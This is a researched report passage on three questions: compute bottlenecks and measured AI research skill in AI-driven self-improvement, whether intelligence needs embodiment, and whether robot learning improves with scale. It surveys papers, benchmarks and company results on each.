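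METR's findings provide newer evidence. Davidson argues that they rule out the most pessimistic views of the compute bottleneck, because extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in compute. That argument depends on which of METR's figures is right. In the table, a σ of 0.5 limits the speedup from labor to a factor of two. If overall progress is twice as fast, algorithmic progress has sped up by more than that, which exceeds the limit. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms and training compute contributed equally before the speedup, algorithmic progress is 1.8 times as fast, which is within the limit. Davidson also thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later.

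Some algorithmic improvements depend on scale, which could limit the loop even if AI researchers could run unlimited experiments. With a fixed amount of training compute, they might invent algorithms that they can't benefit from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that laboratories may have found such algorithms because they kept buying more compute, and that they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs if compute stopped growing. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain.

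Work that only people can do is another possible limit. In Tadepalli's model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. The tasks are complements, so a huge supply of AI labor for some tasks can't fully make up for a shortage of human labor for others.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs less compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. The study recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. The model or the expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

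A model that matches the expert's final score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled about every 3 months since. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but the growth in their final scores has not accelerated. Relative to the experts' scores, those final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

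Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people. But it does mean that the fast trend comes from fairly ordinary optimization, which may not be enough to sustain it.

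The tasks were also tidier than real research, with one chip and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to an open research competition, in which participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible and each record builds on earlier ones. METR researchers estimated from interviews with contributors that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human labor fell much more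 slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with agents quickly using up the easy improvements.

Reasoning for longer between experiments may help somewhat. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 do this, which raised its multiplier by 38% and its cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the change in the multiplier ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

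## Does intelligence need sensing and acting in the world?

The AI agents that write code and choose experiments at Anthropic take in text and computer files, and they act by producing more text. Many roboticists, psychologists and philosophers would have expected this approach to fail because they hold that intelligence depends on embodiment, meaning sensors and effectors (such as cameras and hands) that connect a system to a physical environment.

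Defenders of embodiment can mean at least three different things:

- Intelligence can't exist without a body.
- Text contains too little information for a machine to learn how the world works.
- A machine that learns without acting will lack particular skills, such as handling objects.

Evidence against one of these claims can leave the others just as plausible, though people often treat them as a single claim. For example, a program that proves theorems in a data center is evidence against the need for a body, but it may be very bad at folding a shirt.

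Definitions can also decide the question in advance. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, points out that nothing is literally disembodied, since a chip is as physical as a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes a narrow sense of cognition, limited to central processing, from a broad sense that includes perception and movement. In the broad sense, intelligence needs a body almost by definition. The real dispute is whether reasoning, language and knowledge need one too.

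### Brooks and the elephants

Most AI programs of the 1980s worked with symbols. In a classic puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, for example, the program received a description of the world in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what. Brooks (1990) proposed the opposite approach in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. His physical grounding hypothesis holds that an intelligent system has to get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals as physical action, so typed input and output are "no longer of interest."

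In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that researchers who describe the world to a program in symbols do the difficult part themselves and leave the program only the easy part. A researcher who tells a program that a room contains a chair, and that people can sit on chairs, has already picked out the few relevant facts from a confusing scene.

Brooks's own robots had layers of simple behaviors, each connecting sensors to motors. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans. The part of its program that found a can turned the robot to face it but sent no signal to the arm. The arm started moving when its own software detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person put there. The robot needed no internal description of the office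 because, in Brooks's phrase, "the world is its own best model." The world is always up to date, and a robot only has to sense it often enough.

Brooks also argued from evolution. By his timeline, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, mammals 250 million and humans 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings, since moving and sensing took so much longer to evolve.

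The timeline is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before the first fish, so most of that time went to the evolution of cells and other early life. The 550 million years since then are still 220 times as long as humans have existed, but the time an ability took to evolve isn't a reliable measure of its difficulty. Evolution favors traits that help animals survive, and reasoning may have come late because few animals would have gained much from it.

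Brooks considered another objection, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start from there. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than his. That was good evidence about how to build robots in 1990, but it didn't show that a machine without a body would reason badly. Brooks called the hypothesis an empirical one and admitted that both camps were relying on hope. The more modest point in his title, that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess, has lasted better.

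### Moravec's paradox

Moravec (1991) had described the same gap between thinking and doing in *The Universal Robot*. He recalled that by 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. When laboratories then connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two chess machines that played as well as the world's top 100 players, but roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

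Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it without noticing, because until recently they had no competition. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) illustrates this with tasks such as long division, in which tens of billions of neurons process about one digit a second. If the brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as the early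 computers.

This explanation is about how much computing a task takes, so it doesn't imply that intelligence needs a body. It even predicts that a machine without one can be good at reasoning. Moravec favored building robots on practical grounds, because engineers could follow the path evolution had already taken.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices or hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks. They concentrate on tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines. Anyone who looks only at these two kinds of task will see a strong pattern. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object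 recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

The criticism undermines Moravec's paradox as a general law, but it weakens his explanation of the paradox less. The breakthrough in computer vision came when researchers began to run neural networks on graphics chips, and Moravec had said all along that vision needed faster computers.

### How do words get their meaning?

A philosophical argument for embodiment starts from the meaning of words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar signs, never to anything outside the dictionary. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts only because they already know another language and the world it describes.

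Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A system first learns to tell one sight or sound from another, then learns which features distinguish a horse from a donkey, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has enough names of this kind, it can learn others from descriptions, without sensing the things they name. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can recognize a zebra from the words "a striped horse" without having seen one before.

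Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks were a natural way to learn the sensory categories. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text still has the dictionary problem. A model that also learns from pictures has part of the connection Harnad asked for.

Ordinary text contains more information than a dictionary, though. Sentences that mention Madrid mention Toledo far more often than Tokyo, so a model can learn some geography from word patterns alone. Harnad is surprised by how far such patterns go. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he denies that ChatGPT understands anything but adds that nobody understands how it performs so well without direct grounding. He suspects that language has helpful regularities that appear only at a very large scale.

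*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, people connect words to things by perceiving them, using them and being held to account for what they say, and the models rely on the connections people have made. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what counts as meaning. If understanding by definition requires a direct link to the senses, no test score can show that a text-trained machine understands. The dictionary comparison was much too pessimistic about what such a machine could do.

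### What babies learn by acting

The psychological case that intelligence needs sensing and acting rests on experiments with infants. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, Smith and Gasser state the embodiment hypothesis, which is that intelligence emerges from sensing and moving as an agent interacts with an environment.

In one experiment, researchers put a toy inside a box with an opening on one side. Nine-month-olds were better at getting the toy out when the box was opaque. When it was clear, they reached straight for the toy and hit the wall. Another team gave eight-month-olds either clear or opaque buckets to play with at home, with no instructions to the parents. A month later, the babies who had played with clear buckets quickly found the openings in clear boxes, while the others still failed. The babies with clear buckets had learned what a solid transparent surface looks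 like by touching surfaces they could see through.

Movement matters too. Babies of eight to ten months usually reach for the old place if they see an experimenter hide a toy several times in one place and then hide it in another. They stop making this mistake at about the time they start to crawl. Researchers put younger babies in wheeled walkers, which let them move on their own three or four months early, and these babies learned to search correctly sooner.

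These experiments are stronger evidence than the evolutionary timeline because acting changed what the babies knew. But they show how babies learn, and there may be other ways to learn the same thing. For example, a language model can read that glass is solid and transparent. Smith and Gasser also give evidence that the senses can substitute for one another, since blind children develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children.

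### How much does a four-year-old see?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the case in bytes. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. LeCun compares this with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, in a calculation that Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes. The optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second, so the child has taken in

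16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴, the same figure as for the language model, and concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

The figure for text is reasonable. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each, come to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The figure for vision is much less certain. In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second:

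| | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve, per second | 20 megabytes | 1 megabyte |
| Seen by age four | 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Vision compared with text | 50 times as much | About the same |

The child's lead in data disappeared because the estimate of how much data vision provides fell and training sets grew. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives a figure of about 2 megabytes per second for the optic nerve, but says the actual information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

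That last point is a bigger problem than any error in the arithmetic. Bytes measure storage, and data can fill a lot of storage without improving a learner's predictions. A camera aimed at a blank wall can record a megabyte every second and provide almost nothing to learn from, while the sentence "things fall when you let go of them" takes up about 40 bytes and sums up many hours of watching.

People also use very little of what their senses take in. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. A fast typist, for example, hits 10 keys a second, and each letter of English text carries only about one bit because the next letter is usually easy to guess. At 10 bits per second, everything a four-year-old has done in 16,000 waking hours comes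 to about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the training text.

That figure isn't a fair measure of learning either. A child who watches a ball roll under a sofa may learn something without showing it in their behavior that day. The amount of useful information in a childhood probably lies between 72 megabytes and LeCun's total, but nobody knows where in that range.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison between human senses and AI training data should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the pictures that current models train on. People who have never seen anything grow up to be as intelligent as everyone else, so a huge stream of visual data can't be necessary. But they do touch things and move around, so this is evidence against comparing sensory input and training data by the number of bytes, not evidence that intelligence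 can develop without a body.

LeCun could respond that children need far fewer words than a model does. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. Chinchilla's training text was roughly 20,000 times as long. Something other than words must make up the difference, and seeing and doing may be a large part of it. The rest could come from a better learning method or from what evolution has built into the brain. These comparisons don't show how much each of the three contributes.

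A machine can watch video without having a body, so LeCun's argument isn't really about bodies. AMI, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is building what he calls world models, which predict the next state of the world from its current state and an action. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss why ordinary prediction works poorly here. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's method therefore learns a simplified description of each scene that leaves out unpredictable details, and makes its predictions about that description. In a 2026 talk covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun said AMI's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens on screen.

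### Experience without a body

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and David Silver argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that machines should learn from what they do, because imitating human text can't take them far beyond what people already know. A model trained on the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and more training on the same writings would not have corrected the mistake. The model would have had to make predictions, try things and see what happened.

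Silver and Sutton therefore expect agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on results in the environment. For example, a person can rate a model's cake recipe by reading it or by baking the cake and tasting it. Only tasting the cake can reveal that an odd-looking recipe is excellent.

None of this requires a body. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. Its environment consisted entirely of software. Acting and being physical are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other:

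| | Learns from records | Learns from its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Software or text | A model in pretraining | AlphaProof, or a coding agent in practice |
| Physical world | A model trained on video | A baby, or a robot that practices |

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence likewise requires an agent to act but not to have a body.

Language models already get some of this experience through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Practice in software is also fast, since a program can run thousands of attempts in the time it takes to bake a cake. But someone has to build the software environment, and an agent can learn from it only what its builders put in or what follows from its rules, whereas baking a real cake can produce results that nobody expected.

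### Proofs from machines without bodies

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their definitions look nearly the same, but the proofs show that the permanent can't be calculated about as fast as the determinant using only additions and multiplications. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

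If solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades counts as intelligence, then intelligence can exist without a body. The unit distance result counts especially against the opposite view because it is about space, yet no one had to move physical objects around to find it.

The results are weaker evidence on whether text is enough, because neither company has fully disclosed its model's training data, and current models generally train on images as well as text. They also practice on problems with checkable answers, so they learn from their own attempts as well as from existing material.

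One reply from defenders of embodiment is that the proofs confirm an old pattern, in which reasoning is easier for machines than physical tasks. Brooks's evolutionary argument treats reasoning as the easy part, and Moravec would have expected machines to master mathematics long before housework. The reply is fair, but defenders who make it give up the claim that a machine needs a body to be intelligent and keep only the claim about particular skills.

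Another reply is that mathematics is unusual. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that the obstacle to machine reasoning is the lack of a quick, accurate check on the answer, which is much harder to get for a legal argument than for a chess move. The paper described AI reasoning in open-ended fields, including scientific research, as still very much unsolved. The proofs fit this account because a program can check them, but they are still far more open-ended than chess, since no rulebook lists the possible ideas for a proof.

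The most interesting reply is that the models inherited their understanding from the writing of mathematicians with bodies, who developed the ideas of number, line and distance over thousands of years. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* takes this position about language in general, holding that any grounding the models have comes from people. This is probably true of how these systems came to exist, but it shows only that a machine's teachers had bodies, not that the machine needs one. A student who learns geometry from books can still prove something that none of the books contain, and AlphaZero learned Go without any human games.

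### What text leaves out

Language models can in effect learn a rough map of the world from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and recorded the numbers inside the network. A simple linear formula could turn those numbers into approximate latitudes and longitudes, including for places that Gurnee and Tegmark hadn't used to fit it. The larger models had more accurate maps.

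A model can also give good answers when its internal map is wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It learned to produce valid routes almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of them running in impossible directions. Forcing the model to take detours made it much less reliable. Models trained on random routes instead of sensible ones ended up with better maps. This fits Smith and Gasser's observation that babies learn a great deal from movements with no goal, although the models learned entirely from text.

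Knowledge of touch and movement seems to be the hardest to get from words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to rate about 4,400 words. Some ratings were abstract, such as how pleasant the thing named by the word is. Others measured how much people experience that thing through senses such as smell or sight, or by using a body part such as a hand or foot. The models agreed well with people on the abstract ratings, less well on the senses and least on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on vision-related ratings.

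We would expect this pattern if text leaves out part of what people learn through their bodies. It also suggests that the missing part is specific, and that adding the right kind of data can supply some of it. All three studies used models that are small or now old, so they are better evidence about which knowledge is hard to get from text than about what the best models lack today.

In the 2026 talk, LeCun pointed to larger failures: there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in all conditions, no household robots, and no machines that could match a house cat's abilities. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that robots won't become dexterous by watching video, because video doesn't record touch. The failures are consistent with the view that machines need to act to gain physical skills, but they could also come from poor hardware, too little robot data or slow onboard computers.

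Researchers who now defend learning by doing have mostly stopped claiming that machines need bodies to think. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that current models can't learn as people do, and proposes a design in which one system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to switch between them. Children do all of this without an engineer collecting their data or choosing their exercises. Language models usually stop learning when their training ends, which limits a model that only writes proofs as much as one that controls a robot.

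## Do robots improve with scale as language models did?

Roboticists are now testing whether machines can learn physical skills the way language models learned language, from an enormous number of examples. Robots get better with more data and larger models, but the evidence covers a much narrower range than it does for text, and even good robot models fail most of the time on some tests.

### From camera images to movements

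In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) dates the robots' "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. This kind of system, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, an instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

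A model that has learned from text and pictures can recognize a shoe, but it still has to learn to pick one up. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the usual method is imitation. A recording of someone doing a task contains the images and positions at each moment and the movement that came next. The model learns to predict that movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

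One complication is that several different movements can be right. If half the people in the recordings reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements knocks the cup over. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, uses a common solution. During training, the software mixes each recorded movement with random noise:

mixture = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise

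The mixture is pure noise when τ is 0 and becomes the real movement as τ approaches 1. The model learns which way to change a mixture to bring it closer to the real movement. To act, it starts from pure noise and makes five such changes. Different starting noise can lead to the left or the right side of the cup, so the model doesn't have to average the two.

Another weakness of imitation is that a small mistake can put the robot in a position that none of the recordings include, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Developers can let the robot work until it goes wrong, then have a person take over and record the correction. They can also have the robot practice the task with reinforcement learning. The startup Physical Intelligence did this with its π*0.6 model in November 2025 to improve both success rates and speed. A rival startup, Generalist, used reinforcement learning in training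 its GEN-1 model, which folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. GEN-1 can also work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone.

### Where the examples come from

Language models had the internet, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements. Developers have five main sources, and each lacks something important.

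| Source | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task | High, because it takes a robot and a trained operator | Variety, natural speed and, usually, a sense of touch |
| Hand-held grippers with cameras, used without a robot | Lower, because people can take them anywhere | The joints and limits of the robot's own body |
| Video of people | Low | Movement commands, forces and exact positions |
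| Simulation | Low once someone has built the scene | Accurate friction and contact |
| Robots already at work | Low, because the robots are doing paid work | Variety, because most robots repeat a few jobs |

Teleoperation records exactly what the robot's motors did. But Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

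People can use hand-held grippers to record training data for robots without using a robot. Xiaomi's team used them to record more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects, in over 1,700 kinds of settings according to the company's summary (Xiaomi, 2026). Labeling the recordings by hand would have been impractical, so software cut them into clips of equal length and an AI model described what changed in each clip, which took about two weeks. After training a robot model on these clips, the team trained it on another 10,000 hours, mostly from real robots, so that it could control a robot's arms and follow ordinary instructions.

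Video is the most plentiful source of training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. But it's very hard to work out precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. *DreamDojo*, a model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, is meant to get around this by inferring a substitute for the actions that video doesn't record. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video.

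Rhoda AI starts with ordinary web video instead. Its model predicts the next few moments as video and converts that prediction into movements, repeating the process with new observations several times a second. According to RoboPapers' *Ep#79*, Rhoda pretrained the model on hundreds of years of video and could then teach it a complex task with as little as 20 hours of recordings. The Robot Report cites a company figure of ten hours of teleoperation in many cases. That would greatly reduce the robot data needed, but measuring the web video's contribution would require training the same model without it for comparison.

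Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny changes in shape and friction that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

### How big is the data gap?

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot teleoperation dataset at the time contained about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

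Goldberg takes the conversion from a post by a Physical Intelligence researcher, and a rough version for text is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping. Reading the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would take

15 trillion × 0.75 / 250 = 45 billion minutes ≈ 750 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

The weakness of comparing robot movement with reading by the hour is that an hour of each contains a different amount of data. A robot with two seven-jointed arms that records its positions 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers an hour, while a person reads only 20,000 tokens. If each number counted as a token, one robot recording nonstop would take about 680 years to produce 15 trillion, and less if camera images were included. But this count overstates the robot's useful data, because an arm's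 position barely changes in a fiftieth of a second. Nobody knows how many hours of movement are worth a trillion tokens of text.

Data collection has also become much faster. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, or 57 years. The collection would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings if it kept growing by 10,000 hours a week, but only 11 years if it doubled every year.

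Generalist's section on its dataset is titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but GEN-1's pretraining recordings come from devices that people wear. Goldberg's estimate is about video paired with a robot's own motor commands, which is still far scarcer.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning isn't reliable enough, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting 100 million packages. That is a lot of data, but it includes no practice at other tasks, such as folding shirts.

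### What the scaling experiments found

Xiaomi's paper has one of the clearest public tests of scale. The team pretrained a model with 5 billion parameters on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error in predicting movements fell at first and then rose as the model overfitted. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error kept falling and ended lowest with 20,000.

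Each version then got the same further training on robot data and tried four household jobs: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. The training data included these jobs, but the test used new rooms and objects. The figure for 10,000 hours is calculated from the reported gain.

| Gripper recordings used in pretraining | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
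| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of recordings, success rose from 61% at 2 billion parameters to 75% at 5 billion and 79% at 10 billion. The team concluded from the prediction errors that data was the main bottleneck. The success rates support this less clearly, because going from 2 to 5 billion parameters added 14 points, while the last doubling of data added 6.

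As pretraining data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or by about 19% with each doubling. If that rate continued, reaching 99% success would take about 15 more doublings, to roughly 650 million hours, or about 75,000 years of recordings. This happens to be close to Goldberg's figure. An eightfold range of data is far too narrow to support such a long extrapolation, but the calculation suggests that general pretraining alone would be a very slow way to make robots reliable.

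The final model used all 100,000 hours, but the scaling test stopped at 20,000 because of the team's compute budget. The results therefore don't show whether the trend continued over the last fivefold increase in data.

Generalist had more data and fitted a scaling law to it:

error = (K/D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and K and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. The error is the difference between predicted and actual movements after further training on those tasks. This error fell on all 16 sets of tasks as pretraining data increased. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist likens this to Moravec's paradox, because language models had stalled in a similar way at only around 10 million parameters.

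The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining raised the success rate, even with only 5.6 hours of data for the task itself. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

By April 2026, GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task to reach 99% on these three:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
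|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The jump from the first column to the second is good evidence that pretraining helps. The jump to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist also changed its algorithms and used reinforcement learning. The company chose which tasks to show, and it acknowledges that some others didn't reach 99%. In another demonstration, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. At 95% confidence, even a perfect run of that length is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.4%.

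### Why a lower error may not finish the job

Prediction error is easy to measure because it doesn't require a robot. Software shows the model a moment from a recording and compares the movement it predicts with the one that came next. But a person made all the earlier movements in that recording, so the model always starts from a sensible position. A working robot has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, and a slightly better prediction may make a big difference to how well it does a task, or none at all.

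Generalist found that even two measures taken from recordings can rank models differently. Pretraining a model on two of a supplier's collections together gave a higher prediction error than pretraining on either alone, but a better score on a second measure, which penalizes movements that people wouldn't make. Generalist suggests that models with low scores on both measures are best for further training by imitation, while a model that predicts less accurately may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning because it tries a wider range of movements.

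In tests of complete tasks, a robot's success depends heavily on whether it has trained on the task. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, separates single skills from longer tasks that combine several. Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of the single skills and 57% of the combinations it had trained on, but only 32% of new combinations. The previous best score on new combinations was 15%.

RoboDojo is much harder. It has more than 42 simulated tasks that test precision, memory, long sequences of steps, changed layouts and open-ended instructions. The model that scored 75% in unfamiliar rooms had an average success rate of 13.9% on RoboDojo, and 3.6% on the open-ended instructions. Its average was still the highest in Xiaomi's comparison, where the runner-up had 8.8%.

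Google's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares its success rates on individual tasks with the earlier model's. The rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are big gains within one generation, but it is unclear from these figures how much came from scale.

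In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order with a 96% success rate, or one failure in every 25 tasks. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Ambi's machines, which do a much narrower job, drop a package a few times an hour. They handle about 520 packages an hour, based on Goldberg's totals, so they succeed more than 99% of the time.

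Robot hands with several fingers are further behind than two-fingered grippers. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google's figures for the model Google released in July 2026. A two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion in 89.6% of attempts, while a five-fingered hand sealed a ziplock bag in 40%.

Robot models also show signs of the flexibility that made large language models so useful. Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.7* (2026) that its model could recombine skills to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and could fold laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google's smaller on-device model can in most cases learn to control a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples.

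Despite both results, robots still need practice on the job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots and adapt the company's models to their work. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), an earlier model ran a robot at a laundry without help 92% of the time, and people had to step in the rest of the time.

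### Will robots follow the same path?

The roboticist Kyle Vedder thinks robots will improve with scale as language models did. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that robotics is where language models were a few years ago, when laboratories were scaling up imitation and starting to select better examples. Robotics researchers already know how much scale matters, but they are short of data. Vedder points to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI pretrained partly on first-person video and teleoperation. It can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

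Vedder doesn't expect imitation alone to make robots reliable. Language models trained only to imitate were often confidently wrong, and reinforcement learning made them much more reliable. Robots have a similar problem, and people can't practically correct them on every new task. Vedder therefore expects developers to copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, have the robot practice there, and move the improved model back to the real robot.

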